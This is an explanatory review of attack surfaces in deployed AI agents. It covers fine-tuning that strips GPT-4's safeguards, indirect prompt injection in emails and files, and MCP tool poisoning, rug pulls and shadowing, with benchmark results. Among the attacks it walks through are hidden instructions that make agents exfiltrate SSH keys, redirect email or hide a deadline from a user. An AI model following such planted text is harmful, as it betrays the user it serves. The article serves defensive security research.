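# Overlooked attack surfaces in deployed frontier models: tools, retrieved documents, plug-ins and fine-tuning interfaces

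## How a deployed model takes in text, tools and training data

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Companies usually wrap such a model in software that lets it search the web, read a customer's files, remember earlier conversations or send email. Some providers also let customers retrain the model on their own data. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can feed something into it or read something out of it. A plain chatbot's attack surface is little more than the box where the user types. Most added features enlarge it because they bring in material that someone other than the user wrote.

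Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe a trade-off between flexibility and security. Their survey places agents (models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until a task is done) on seven scales, such as how much outside data the agent reads and whether it keeps a memory between sessions. An agent nearer the flexible end of a scale can do more for its user but also gives an attacker more ways to attack, because of how a request travels through the system.

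### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant whether it will rain during Saturday's site visit. The assistant needs the visit plan from the company's files and a forecast from a weather service.

Before the user types anything, the software has prepared an opening block of text. Part of it is the system prompt, the standing instructions of the company that built the assistant. Another part gives each available tool's name, a plain-language description of what it does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments it takes. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a documentation page for developers who use the Claude models, explains that the interface combines the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt into a single system prompt. Text written by a tool's author therefore sits in the same block as the company's instructions.

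Products with a memory add a passage about the user to the model's input. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT that condenses many past conversations into a memory, which later conversations receive as context. OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work* compares this with custom instructions, the standing preferences that a user sets by hand. Memory can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to another OpenAI help page, so some of it may come from text that the user never wrote.

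When her question arrives, the assistant looks for the visit plan. Engineers call this step retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways attackers can get into agent systems, describes the usual procedure. A retriever converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages in an index with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the model's input.

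The model still lacks a forecast, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the weather tool and gives a place and a date. According to Anthropic, when developers supply their own tools, their software rather than the model extracts the tool name and arguments from the model's output, runs the tool and returns the result. The model then either calls another tool or writes its answer.

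The model receives all of these inputs as one stream of text, called the context window. OpenAI prints a complete example in its guide to harmony, the format it used to train its gpt-oss models and designed to resemble the interface of its commercial ones. Each message opens with a special marker and a short header naming the role, and closes with another marker. In the example, the instructions, tool descriptions, user's question, model's earlier reasoning, tool call and weather data form a single string. The software converts this string into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes. Anthropic likewise includes tool names, descriptions, schemas and results in the token count it uses to charge developers. The software resends the accumulated string after each tool result, so a sentence from the first result is normally still there at the tenth step.

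The headers do carry rank. OpenAI's guide puts system messages at the top, then developer, user and assistant messages, with tool output at the bottom. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar chain of command, in which every instruction has a level of authority. The Model Spec is OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A passage of it quoted in the essay *On OpenAI's Model Spec* requires models to treat attachments and tool outputs as untrusted data, and any instructions inside them only as information. But a model learns this ranking in training, and may apply it well or badly. The context window has no separate channel for data, whereas a program can send a database its command and the customer's data separately, so that the database never treats a customer's name as a command.

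A fine-tuning interface lets a customer change the model itself. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI's version worked: the customer uploads examples, each with a system message, a user prompt and the desired answer, and OpenAI trains a separate copy of the model on them. Training changes the copy's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The customer can use the copy but never sees the weights. Someone reading the logs could find an instruction planted in a document, but altered weights add nothing to the context window that a reader could find. They affect every later request to that copy, though not the copies that other customers use.

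### Three attackers, and the jailbreaker

An outsider can attack an assistant without having an account on it, by writing a web page, email or shared document and waiting for someone's assistant to read it. This is called indirect prompt injection if the text contains instructions meant for the model. Kim and colleagues call the outsider's position the most constrained one, but highly realistic. The attacker may want anything the victim's assistant can reach, such as private files, a payment or a favourable word about a product. The attack doesn't always require instructions. Kim and colleagues list false data as a separate method, for instance a wrong value that the agent then uses in a financial transaction.

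The maker of a tool or connector (a plug-in, app or server that links the model to an outside service) is in a stronger position. The maker's description of the tool enters the context window before the user asks anything, and the maker's code runs whenever the model calls the tool. Dehghantanha gives the example of a calculator plug-in that behaves normally until certain prompts appear and then acts with the agent's privileges. Such an attacker wants lasting access, which can reach many users at once if the tool is popular. An honest maker's tool can give an attacker the same access if the attacker takes over the service behind it.

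A paying customer, who has a contract with the provider and uses the features it sells, may also be an attacker. Some customers want a model without safeguards for their own use. Others want a product that works against the people who use it, by spreading falsehoods or recommending harmful downloads. Pelrine and colleagues focus on this kind of malicious developer, but they note that a customer can also be a victim, because a company that trains on material from its own users may take in examples that an outsider planted.

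Much safety testing has focused on jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model into producing what its safeguards forbid. Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguishes jailbreaks from prompt injection. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, and the request is usually objectionable whoever makes it, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim and the request may be ordinary. An email assistant normally forwards files, for example, and doing so becomes an attack only because a stranger asked for it. A model that refused every request for bomb-making instructions could therefore still forward the file.

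The categories overlap. Injected text can use jailbreaking techniques, and a customer who retrains their own copy of a model to remove its safeguards gets the result a jailbreaker seeks through prompts. Researchers have also studied the other paths more recently. Kim and colleagues criticise general surveys of AI security for overlooking the wider attack surface that agents create, but in a search that ran to October 2025 they found 128 papers on agent security, including 51 on attack methods and 60 on defences.

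### Attack success rates

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. The two rates can differ widely. If a team tries ten attacks on each of fifty scenarios, and exactly one attack works in each of twenty scenarios and none works in the rest, the rate is 4% per attempt and 40% per scenario.

A low success rate per attempt matters less when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 1% per attempt, the chance is about 63% over a hundred attempts. The formula is only a rough guide because real attempts are seldom independent. A model that resists one wording will often resist a similar one.

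Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. They can check a log to see whether money left an account, but they need a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, and in recent work that judge is often another language model.

### FAR AI's tests of GPT-4

Pelrine and colleagues examined these paths together in a study that the research organisation FAR AI published in December 2023. They write that earlier attack research had typically assumed an attacker with either full access to the weights or only a text box. They tested three kinds of access between these extremes on GPT-4: fine-tuning, function calling (OpenAI's name for tool calls) and knowledge retrieval from uploaded files. OpenAI offered the last two through the Assistants API, which companies could use to build assistants into their own applications.

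To test fine-tuning, the team gave each version of the model 520 harmful requests from a public test set. An unmodified GPT-4, given OpenAI's usage policy, scored each response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate, a per-request attack success rate, is the share of responses that scored 5, meaning full compliance. GPT-4's rate rose from 0.8% to 71.2% after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples with answers that the source dataset labels safe. The team had phrased the requests to coax out an answer, and they repeated the test with plain questions.

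| Share of 520 responses scored 5 out of 5 | GPT-4, coaxing | GPT-4, plain | GPT-3.5, coaxing | GPT-3.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.8% | 0.0% | 63.7% | 12.7% |
| After 1,000 everyday instruction examples | 1.3% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 21.5% |
| After 100 benign examples | 71.2% | 37.3% | 78.5% | 51.5% |

Phrasing accounts for a good part of the headline figure, but even with plain questions GPT-4 went from never complying fully to doing so more than a third of the time. The choice of examples also mattered, since fine-tuning on a thousand everyday instructions barely changed GPT-4's willingness to comply. Pelrine and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Samyak Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper around a model's abilities and changes little underneath. If so, harmless training can replace a safety wrapper with a neutral one, though the thousand-example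 result fits that account less well. The scores measure only willingness, so a response could earn a 5 and still contain bad information.

OpenAI screened the training data that customers uploaded, and the filter rejected the openly harmful sets for GPT-4. Researchers still got several harmful datasets past it. In one experiment, 15 slanted examples, under 1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers to 20 questions about Hillary Clinton from 5% to 30%, and 30 examples raised it to 100%. The model trained on 30 scored 83.0% on a standard knowledge test, against 82.2% for the original, so a routine quality check would not have revealed the slant. Another model produced correct email addresses for 10 out of 20 AI researchers, though eight of the ten were easy to guess from the person's name.

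Pelrine and colleagues demonstrated attacks on assistants but did not report success rates. To test function calling, they built an assistant for an invented food delivery service and played a hostile user. The assistant disclosed the full schema of its functions on request. It then called any of them with whatever values the user supplied, without checking these against the types in the schema. It also proposed and attempted an SQL injection, which smuggles a database command through an input field, against one of the developer's own functions. Like a jailbreaker, the attacker is a user of the model, but he targets the company's systems rather than forbidden text. Pelrine and colleagues conclude that developers must treat every function a model can call as cautiously as one exposed to the public.

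To test retrieval, the team acted as an outside attacker and planted instructions in a file. When a user asked for a summary, the assistant followed the instructions. One file led it to give a negative account of a neutral encyclopaedia article, and another led it to call a function that transferred money. The attack worked wherever the instructions appeared in the document, as long as the retriever fetched that portion. If the user asked about a different section, the model never read the instructions and the attack failed, as one would expect if the attack works through the context window. The team also checked whether GPT-4 gave function outputs and retrieved text more authority than the user's words, which would have opened a new way to jailbreak it. It did not, though the team advised repeating the test on later models.

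The OpenAI products tested in this work are being retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a page of notices to developers, gives 26 August 2026 as the shutdown date for the Assistants API, whose features OpenAI planned to move to the Responses API. GPT-4 and customers' fine-tuned versions of it are due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning closes to new training jobs on 6 January 2027. Pelrine and colleagues expected many of their attacks to work on later models with similar features, because none of the attacks relied on the details of GPT-4, but they could test only GPT-4 and called this a conjecture.

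## Instructions hidden in tool results

FAR AI's researchers hid instructions in an uploaded file, but an attacker can hide them in anything a tool returns, such as an email, a calendar entry, a product review or a web page. Tool descriptions can contain instructions too.

### An email assistant and a marketing message

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example. A user asks her assistant to check for urgent emails. The model writes a tool call that fetches recent messages, and the software returns them together as one tool result. One message concerns a contract deadline. Another looks like marketing, but its body contains instructions for the assistant to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary.

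Both messages are now in the context window, and the model generates the next piece of text. If it treats the passage as part of an advertisement, it includes the deadline in its summary. If it treats the passage as an instruction, it writes a second tool call, which marks the deadline email as read. The software allows this call because the assistant has permission to change the status of emails and users often ask it to do so. The model then summarizes everything else. The user sees only the summary, so she misses the deadline and doesn't know that anything went wrong.

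The attacker needed only the user's email address. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a 2026 paper on agents that act without waiting for a request, argues that the attack works when the model confuses authority over content with authority over the user's task. Under the paper's distinction, whoever writes a web page may decide what it contains, and a tool provider may decide what data the tool returns, but neither has the right to change the user's task.

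### Why software cannot simply separate instructions from data

SQL injection is a similar problem in databases, and its standard remedy is the parameterised query. The program sends the command and the customer's data to the database separately, so the database never runs the data as part of the command.

Many security professionals expect prompt injection to have a remedy like the one for SQL injection. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls that expectation dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. His example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score each candidate's CV. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may do so. As in SQL injection, data has turned into an instruction. But a database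 engine handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that existing difference. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, with no separate operations for following instructions and reading data.

Developers can train a model to give instructions priority over data, mark which passages are data, or scan for suspicious text. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one. They make an attack less likely but don't rule it out, and he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in his phrase, "inherently confusable",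 so a company should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

His argument shows that nothing guarantees the separation, but it leaves open how well a model can learn it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* by looking at models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and its answer. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to tell which markers surrounded a passage. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the markers' effect on the model.

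The team applied the probe to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, as it processed a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no markers and 85% when the team marked the whole conversation as the user's words. The model's internal representation of who was speaking depended much more on the style of the text than on the label. This favours attackers, who can choose the style of the text they write even though the provider controls the labels.

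The same measure also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues rewrote the attack text to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the attacks succeed partly because of their style.

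A model could carry the information that a passage is data and still follow instructions in it. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe could still read roles from a model's internal state when the content and format of the text changed. But the paper warns that being able to read a distinction inside a model doesn't show which part of that state determines the next action. Editing the internal state at the injected passage, or just before the agent acted, lowered attack success, while similar edits at random positions had little effect.

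### Early studies and AgentDojo

Dziemian and colleagues credit Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with distinguishing direct from indirect injection. The Greshake paper, *Not What You've Signed Up For*, concerned real applications built on language models.

Agents made hidden instructions more dangerous because a hijacked model could now take actions as well as give bad answers. InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark, has 1,054 test cases. GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 24% of them, according to *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026).

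Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo the same year, and it is still widely used. It pairs an ordinary task for the user with a different task for the attacker. A user might ask what she spent in March, while a transaction record returned by the banking tool contains an instruction to change her password. The attacker controls only the content of tool results and can't see the system prompt or the tool definitions. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a version with 949 such pairs, of which 560 concern office work, 144 banking, 140 travel and 105 the messaging service Slack.

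AgentDojo checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it completed the attacker's. Both checks are necessary because a model that refused everything would block every attack but be useless, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) explains.

Neither check measures whether the user could find out about the attack. Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks on four models and divided them by whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. In 71% of the cases where it did, the agent had stopped right after the injected action, while in 68% of the cases where it didn't, the agent had returned to the user's task before replying. The researchers attribute this to the fact that an agent's final reply tends to describe whatever it did last. An agent can therefore hide an attack without intending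 to deceive, by finishing the user's task.

A fixed benchmark also goes out of date. Developers can train against known attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks have broken defences that had a 0% attack success rate in earlier tests. Competitions avoid this problem by paying people to invent attacks on current models.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and reported the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded.

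The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, health care or controlling a home, in 15 it worked on software, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Each scenario supplied a conversation up to the point where the agent read outside data, and the participant wrote the text for one slot in that data. The harmful action was always related to the agent's current work, as in the deadline email scenario.

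Up to two judges decided whether an attack had succeeded. The tool judge was an ordinary program that compared the agent's actions with the target, such as calling a certain function with certain arguments. The prompt judge was a language model that read the agent's visible reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a threshold of 7. One criterion was always concealment, so the attack failed if the reply mentioned suspicious text, questioned the instruction or asked the user to confirm it. In some scenarios the agent also had to give the user a false reason for its action. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the tool judge and two used only the prompt judge.

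Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the final reply. Most products can also show a log of tool calls, but the logs are long and hard to check. This requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the tool judge about 16% of the time, and 53% of those cases also passed the prompt judge, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 24% of the cases that passed the tool judge also passed the prompt judge, so its rate of harmful action was roughly four times its published rate of 0.5%.

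These published rates, the highest and lowest in the competition, are shares of all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. They leave out four scenarios from a pilot round. The models look much less secure when counted by scenario, since participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace for every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

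The Claude and GPT models were the hardest to attack. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Across all the models, the correlation between attack success and score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was weak (*r* = −0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% of the time on Kimi K2. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were harder to attack, with success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than raw ability.

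#### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, the team tried each of 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked least often on Claude Opus 4.5 (2.5%) and most often on Qwen3 VL 235B (53%). On Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, 16% of them worked, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks transferred much better from well-defended models to weaker ones than the other way around. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that an attack that beats a well-defended model exploits something basic about how models follow instructions, whereas cruder attacks also work on weaker models. Forty-four attacks are a small sample,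 but the pattern recurs across the other models.

An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one model and use it on many. The team found 63 nearly identical attacks by one participant that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Each presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own controls. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise suggests that such attacks exploit weaknesses the models share.

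#### How far the rates apply to real products

Participants had advantages that real attackers seldom have. They could read the conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to produce. The sender of a real marketing email would have to guess that the deadline email existed. The organisers also had providers switch off the filters that normally screen a model's input and output. But each attack had to succeed within a single turn, so participants could not lead the agent astray gradually, and most attacks counted only if they stayed hidden. Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability and warn against reading them as the frequency of real-world attacks.

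The organisers turned off thinking, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, for all but three of the models. They did this to be fair to models that lack the feature, but many products leave it on. The only direct comparison is for Kimi K2. In the later test, 30% of the attacks succeeded against it with thinking on and 35% with thinking off. The team also judged each attack only once, and many failed when repeated on the same model.

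Companies whose models took part helped design the competition, and Anthropic, whose model did best, proposed it. Gray Swan wrote the report and hid the models' names from participants, which makes deliberate favouritism less likely. But the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so skilled participants could still have spent more effort on some models than on others.

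### What makes an injection succeed

The Arena's data suggest that an attack's success depends more on the model than on the style of the attack. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, such as claiming urgency, impersonating an authority or inventing an error message. Success rates ranged from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for fake reasoning, a much narrower range than the one across models. The comparison is rough because participants chose their own strategies, and a typical attempt used about four at once.

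#### Where the agent meets the instruction

Rashidi tested whether it matters how early the agent reads the planted instruction. He gave ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and tool calls, 20 tasks, each designed around a sequence of three calls. In separate trials he put the instruction in the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth call. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, carried out the attacker's action in 12 of 20 trials when the instruction was in the first result, four when it was in the second, two when it was in the third, and none when it was in the fourth or fifth.

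The agent followed later instructions less often mostly because it finished its task before reading them. When the instruction was in the second result, the agent finished without reading that far in 13 of 20 trials. When it did read the instruction, it obeyed in 12 of 18 trials at the first position, four of seven at the second and two of seven at the third. The agent may become more resistant as it works, but there are too few trials to establish this. No task required a fourth call.

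Rashidi suggests that developers could clean only the first tool result and stop 67% of successful attacks. This would be risky for most products because the figure comes from one weak model on very short tasks, and an agent with longer tasks would read many more results. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the hidden instruction at any position, but in nine of the 20 trials that placed it in the first result, the model called no tools and so never received it.

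#### Whether the instruction fits the user's task

A model may also be more likely to follow an injected instruction if it can do so without abandoning the user's request. The most direct test comes from a forum post that has not been peer reviewed and that the forum's automated screening rejected under a rule against text written with language models. Its author planted harmless instructions in tool results and tried each one six times on 16 large models. When the instruction asked the models to add a marker phrase to their answer, they complied in 85 of 96 trials (88.5%). When it asked them, in an equally calm tone, to give the phrase instead of an answer, they complied in 33 of 96 (34.4%). They complied with a more forceful version of the second request at a similar rate, 38.5%.

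According to the post, its scoring made the first kind of instruction easier to pass, so the gap may be exaggerated. A model might also recognise a meaningless marker phrase as part of a test. The Arena can't settle the matter because all of its harmful actions were related to the agent's task. But the idea fits what Lee and colleagues saw in the attacks that users had no chance of noticing, where the agent usually carried out the injected action and then finished the user's task. If the idea is right, tests with instructions that tell the agent to drop everything understate the danger of small additions.

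#### Which channel brings it in

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, compared different ways of attacking OpenClaw, an agent that can read its owner's email, join group chats, run programs and move money. They used a working installation rather than a simulation, with test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They ran 169 attacks, each with one of five goals, such as forwarding a summary of the inbox to a stranger or turning off the firewall. The rates below are shares of these attacks.

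| Model | Group chat (15 cases) | Email (50) | Local document (50) | Online tutorial (50) | Code repository (4) | All cases (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 0% | 100% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 0% | 100% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 20% | 100% | 29.6% |

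Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 cases, 15 of them in group chats and two in code repositories. It followed only one of the 150 instructions planted in emails, documents and tutorials, which reach the model as tool results. GLM-5 followed 28 of the same 150, nearly all of them in local documents. Training can evidently make a large difference to how a model treats tool results, although, as David C argues, it can't provide a guarantee.

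Unlike the other attacks, the repository attacks put the harmful behaviour in program code that ran when the agent installed or imported it, so the model didn't have to obey any instruction. Zhao and colleagues had only four cases, so they treat the result as a warning, not as an estimate of how often such attacks succeed. They didn't repeat trials to measure chance variation. They relied partly on a language model to judge success, but checked emails, transactions and system settings where they could.

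They traced the group-chat failures to OpenClaw's own software. By default, OpenClaw lets anyone in a group address the agent. It labels email and web page content as tool results, but gives every group message the same "user" label as the owner's requests. The attackers only had to ask for what they wanted. Even a model that followed these labels perfectly would have mistaken a stranger's request for its owner's, so the developers of such an agent would have to fix its message labels before better model training could help.

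## Tool descriptions, plug-ins and connectors

A tool's description is in the model's context window from the start, so whoever writes it can influence the model even if the model never uses the tool. By contrast, an instruction in an email or web page reaches the model only after the model calls a tool that fetches it.

Much of the research on this problem concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which servers offer tools and data to AI applications. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, and *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes that tens of thousands of MCP servers appeared in less than a year. The application connects to each server the user has added, requests a list of its tools, and copies their names and descriptions into the model's context. The server's operator writes those descriptions and may be a stranger to both the user and the application's developer.

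### Invariant Labs' demonstrations

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this kind of attack "tool poisoning" and demonstrated it on Cursor, a popular coding assistant. Researchers at the security company built a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read two private files on the user's computer and pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument. One file typically holds the credentials for a user's other MCP servers, and the other was an SSH key, which lets its holder log in to other machines. Cursor's agent read both files and sent them to the malicious server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but even the expanded approval dialog did not show the key.

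A user who reads the whole description before connecting a server might notice such instructions. But many applications don't show all of it, and the server's operator can replace a harmless description with a harmful one after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull and compares it to attacks on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where attackers can upload a package and add harmful code later. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a set of security tests for MCP, included rug pulls against three applications. The attack succeeded less often in Cursor than in the other two, but none of the three had an authentication mechanism that would prevent it.

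A malicious server can also interfere with a trusted one. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers: a trusted one with a tool for sending email, and a malicious one with a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. Cursor's agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack works without the agent calling the adding tool, so the log may show the user only the call to the trusted email tool. The attacker's address appeared only in that call's arguments.

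This is known as tool shadowing. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) tested it in three coding assistants, Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. The attack worked in most combinations of assistant and model, with one failure for GPT-4o in Windsurf. The assistants ran the email tool with whatever recipient the model supplied, without checking it. Every application in the study except Cline showed short summaries by default, which could hide a call's arguments.

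Simon Willison wrote about rug pulls and shadowing in April 2025. He argues that anyone who combines untrusted text with tools that can act for the user lets attackers make those tools do whatever they want.

### Tools written to be chosen

A tool's maker may want the model to choose its tool over a rival's, either to win business or, if the maker is an attacker, to collect the data that users send to the tool. The model chooses largely by the tool's name and description, which the maker writes.

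*MCPSecBench* gave assistants a choice between a harmless system utility and a malicious tool with a nearly identical name. They chose the malicious tool every time. In another test, a malicious tool's description closely matched the user's request, and the assistants consistently chose it over the harmless alternative. *MCPSecBench* attributes this to a selection process that gives more weight to matching words than to a tool's verified origin. A model can hardly take origin into account if the application doesn't identify each tool's publisher.

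*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) cites two attacks from 2025, ToolHijacker and ToolCommander, that used malicious or manipulated descriptions to influence a model's choice of tool.

### How often models follow a poisoned description

*MCPTox* measures tool poisoning with 1,348 test cases, which Wang and colleagues built from the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers, with 353 tools in all. Each case pairs an ordinary request with a poisoned tool, which the researchers added to the list that the model reads. Some poisoned tools imitate a useful function, such as telling the time, but their descriptions tell the model to take another action first. Others pose as a background check that applies whenever the user works with files. A third group changes an argument of a legitimate call, such as the recipient of an email. Language models drafted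 the cases, and the researchers checked each one by hand.

An attack counted as successful only if the model called one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the attacker's action. Calling the poisoned tool itself counted as a failure, because a user would find that more suspicious. On average across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses. The rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%. Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of its valid responses. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction or called the poisoned tool.

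Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their highest scores are weak evidence for this, because the top three models, o1-mini, Phi-4 (70.2%) and GPT-4o-mini (61.8%), were all small for their time. General ability also explained little of the difference in vulnerability between models in Gray Swan's competition. The models in *MCPTox* date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates can't be applied to current models. The researchers also recorded only the calls that the models wrote, not what would have happened if the software had run them.

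Wang and colleagues took attack texts from older benchmarks, which plant instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions, where almost none worked. They attribute this to the texts' simplicity, since the texts demand an action but don't specify when the model should take it. An attacker writing for descriptions would supply a condition and a plausible reason. Unadapted attack texts therefore seem less dangerous in descriptions than in results, though a later experiment found that this depends heavily on the model.

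### The same text in two places

Sakib and colleagues ran that experiment on 13 models with AgentDojo, whose tasks cover banking, Slack, travel and office work. They gave the attacker control of one tool. They added the same attack text to the tool's result in half of the trials and to its description in the other half. The user's task, the attacker's goal and the test of success stayed the same. The rates below are shares of attack attempts, averaged over the four kinds of work.

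Averaged over all the models, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time through tool results and 31.5% through tool descriptions, but the gap was far larger for individual models. Gemini 3 Flash followed the attacker's text 8.8% of the time in results and 74.6% in descriptions, while GPT-4.1 followed it 54.9% of the time in results and 6.8% in descriptions. GPT-5.4 never carried out the attack in 403 attempts through results, but the same text succeeded 29.4% of the time in descriptions, so testing only results would have missed this vulnerability.

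Moving the attack from results to descriptions also changed which models looked safer, reversing the order of 35 of the 78 possible pairs.

To find out how much a tester misses by attacking only through results, Sakib and colleagues compared three ways of testing:

| How the tester chooses where to attack | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Always through results | 37.5% |
| Through whichever place worked better on the same model in the other three kinds of work | 44.0% |
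| Through both places, keeping the higher rate | 46.5% |

The 46.5% figure requires the tester to try everything, while the 44.0% figure comes from predicting where a model is more vulnerable. To choose where to attack a model in banking, for instance, the tester looks at how the same model did in Slack, travel and office work. This picked the more vulnerable place in 76.9% of cases. Past tests of a model therefore give some guidance on how to attack it in a new setting, but thirteen models are too few to measure the benefit well. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over results-only testing runs from −1.5 to 18.2 percentage points, so there may be no gain.

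Without Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, the gap between 37.5% and 46.5% shrinks from about nine points to about two. A test that measures only results is therefore reasonably accurate for most of the models in the study but badly wrong for a few.

The experiment doesn't explain why the models differ. Developers may have trained some of them mainly to resist instructions in tool results, which have received more attention. Training a model to rank its sources by authority could also help the attacker here, since tool descriptions often share a block with the developer's own instructions, while tool results rank lowest.

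#### Defences that leave descriptions exposed

The same study tried three defences on three of the models, using only the banking tasks.

| Defence | Attack success through results | Attack success through descriptions | User's tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking off untrusted text with delimiters | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
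| Filtering out tools and their descriptions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request cut attacks through tool results by more than two fifths but didn't help with attacks through tool descriptions. Delimiters, a form of spotlighting, barely helped with either. Sakib and colleagues describe both defences as effective on results, but their figures support that only for repetition. The filter stopped every attack by withholding tool specifications from the model, but the agent then completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks. The study covered three models and one kind of work, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that a defence can look useful when tested on results while more than half of the attacks through descriptions still succeed.

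### ChatGPT apps that share a conversation

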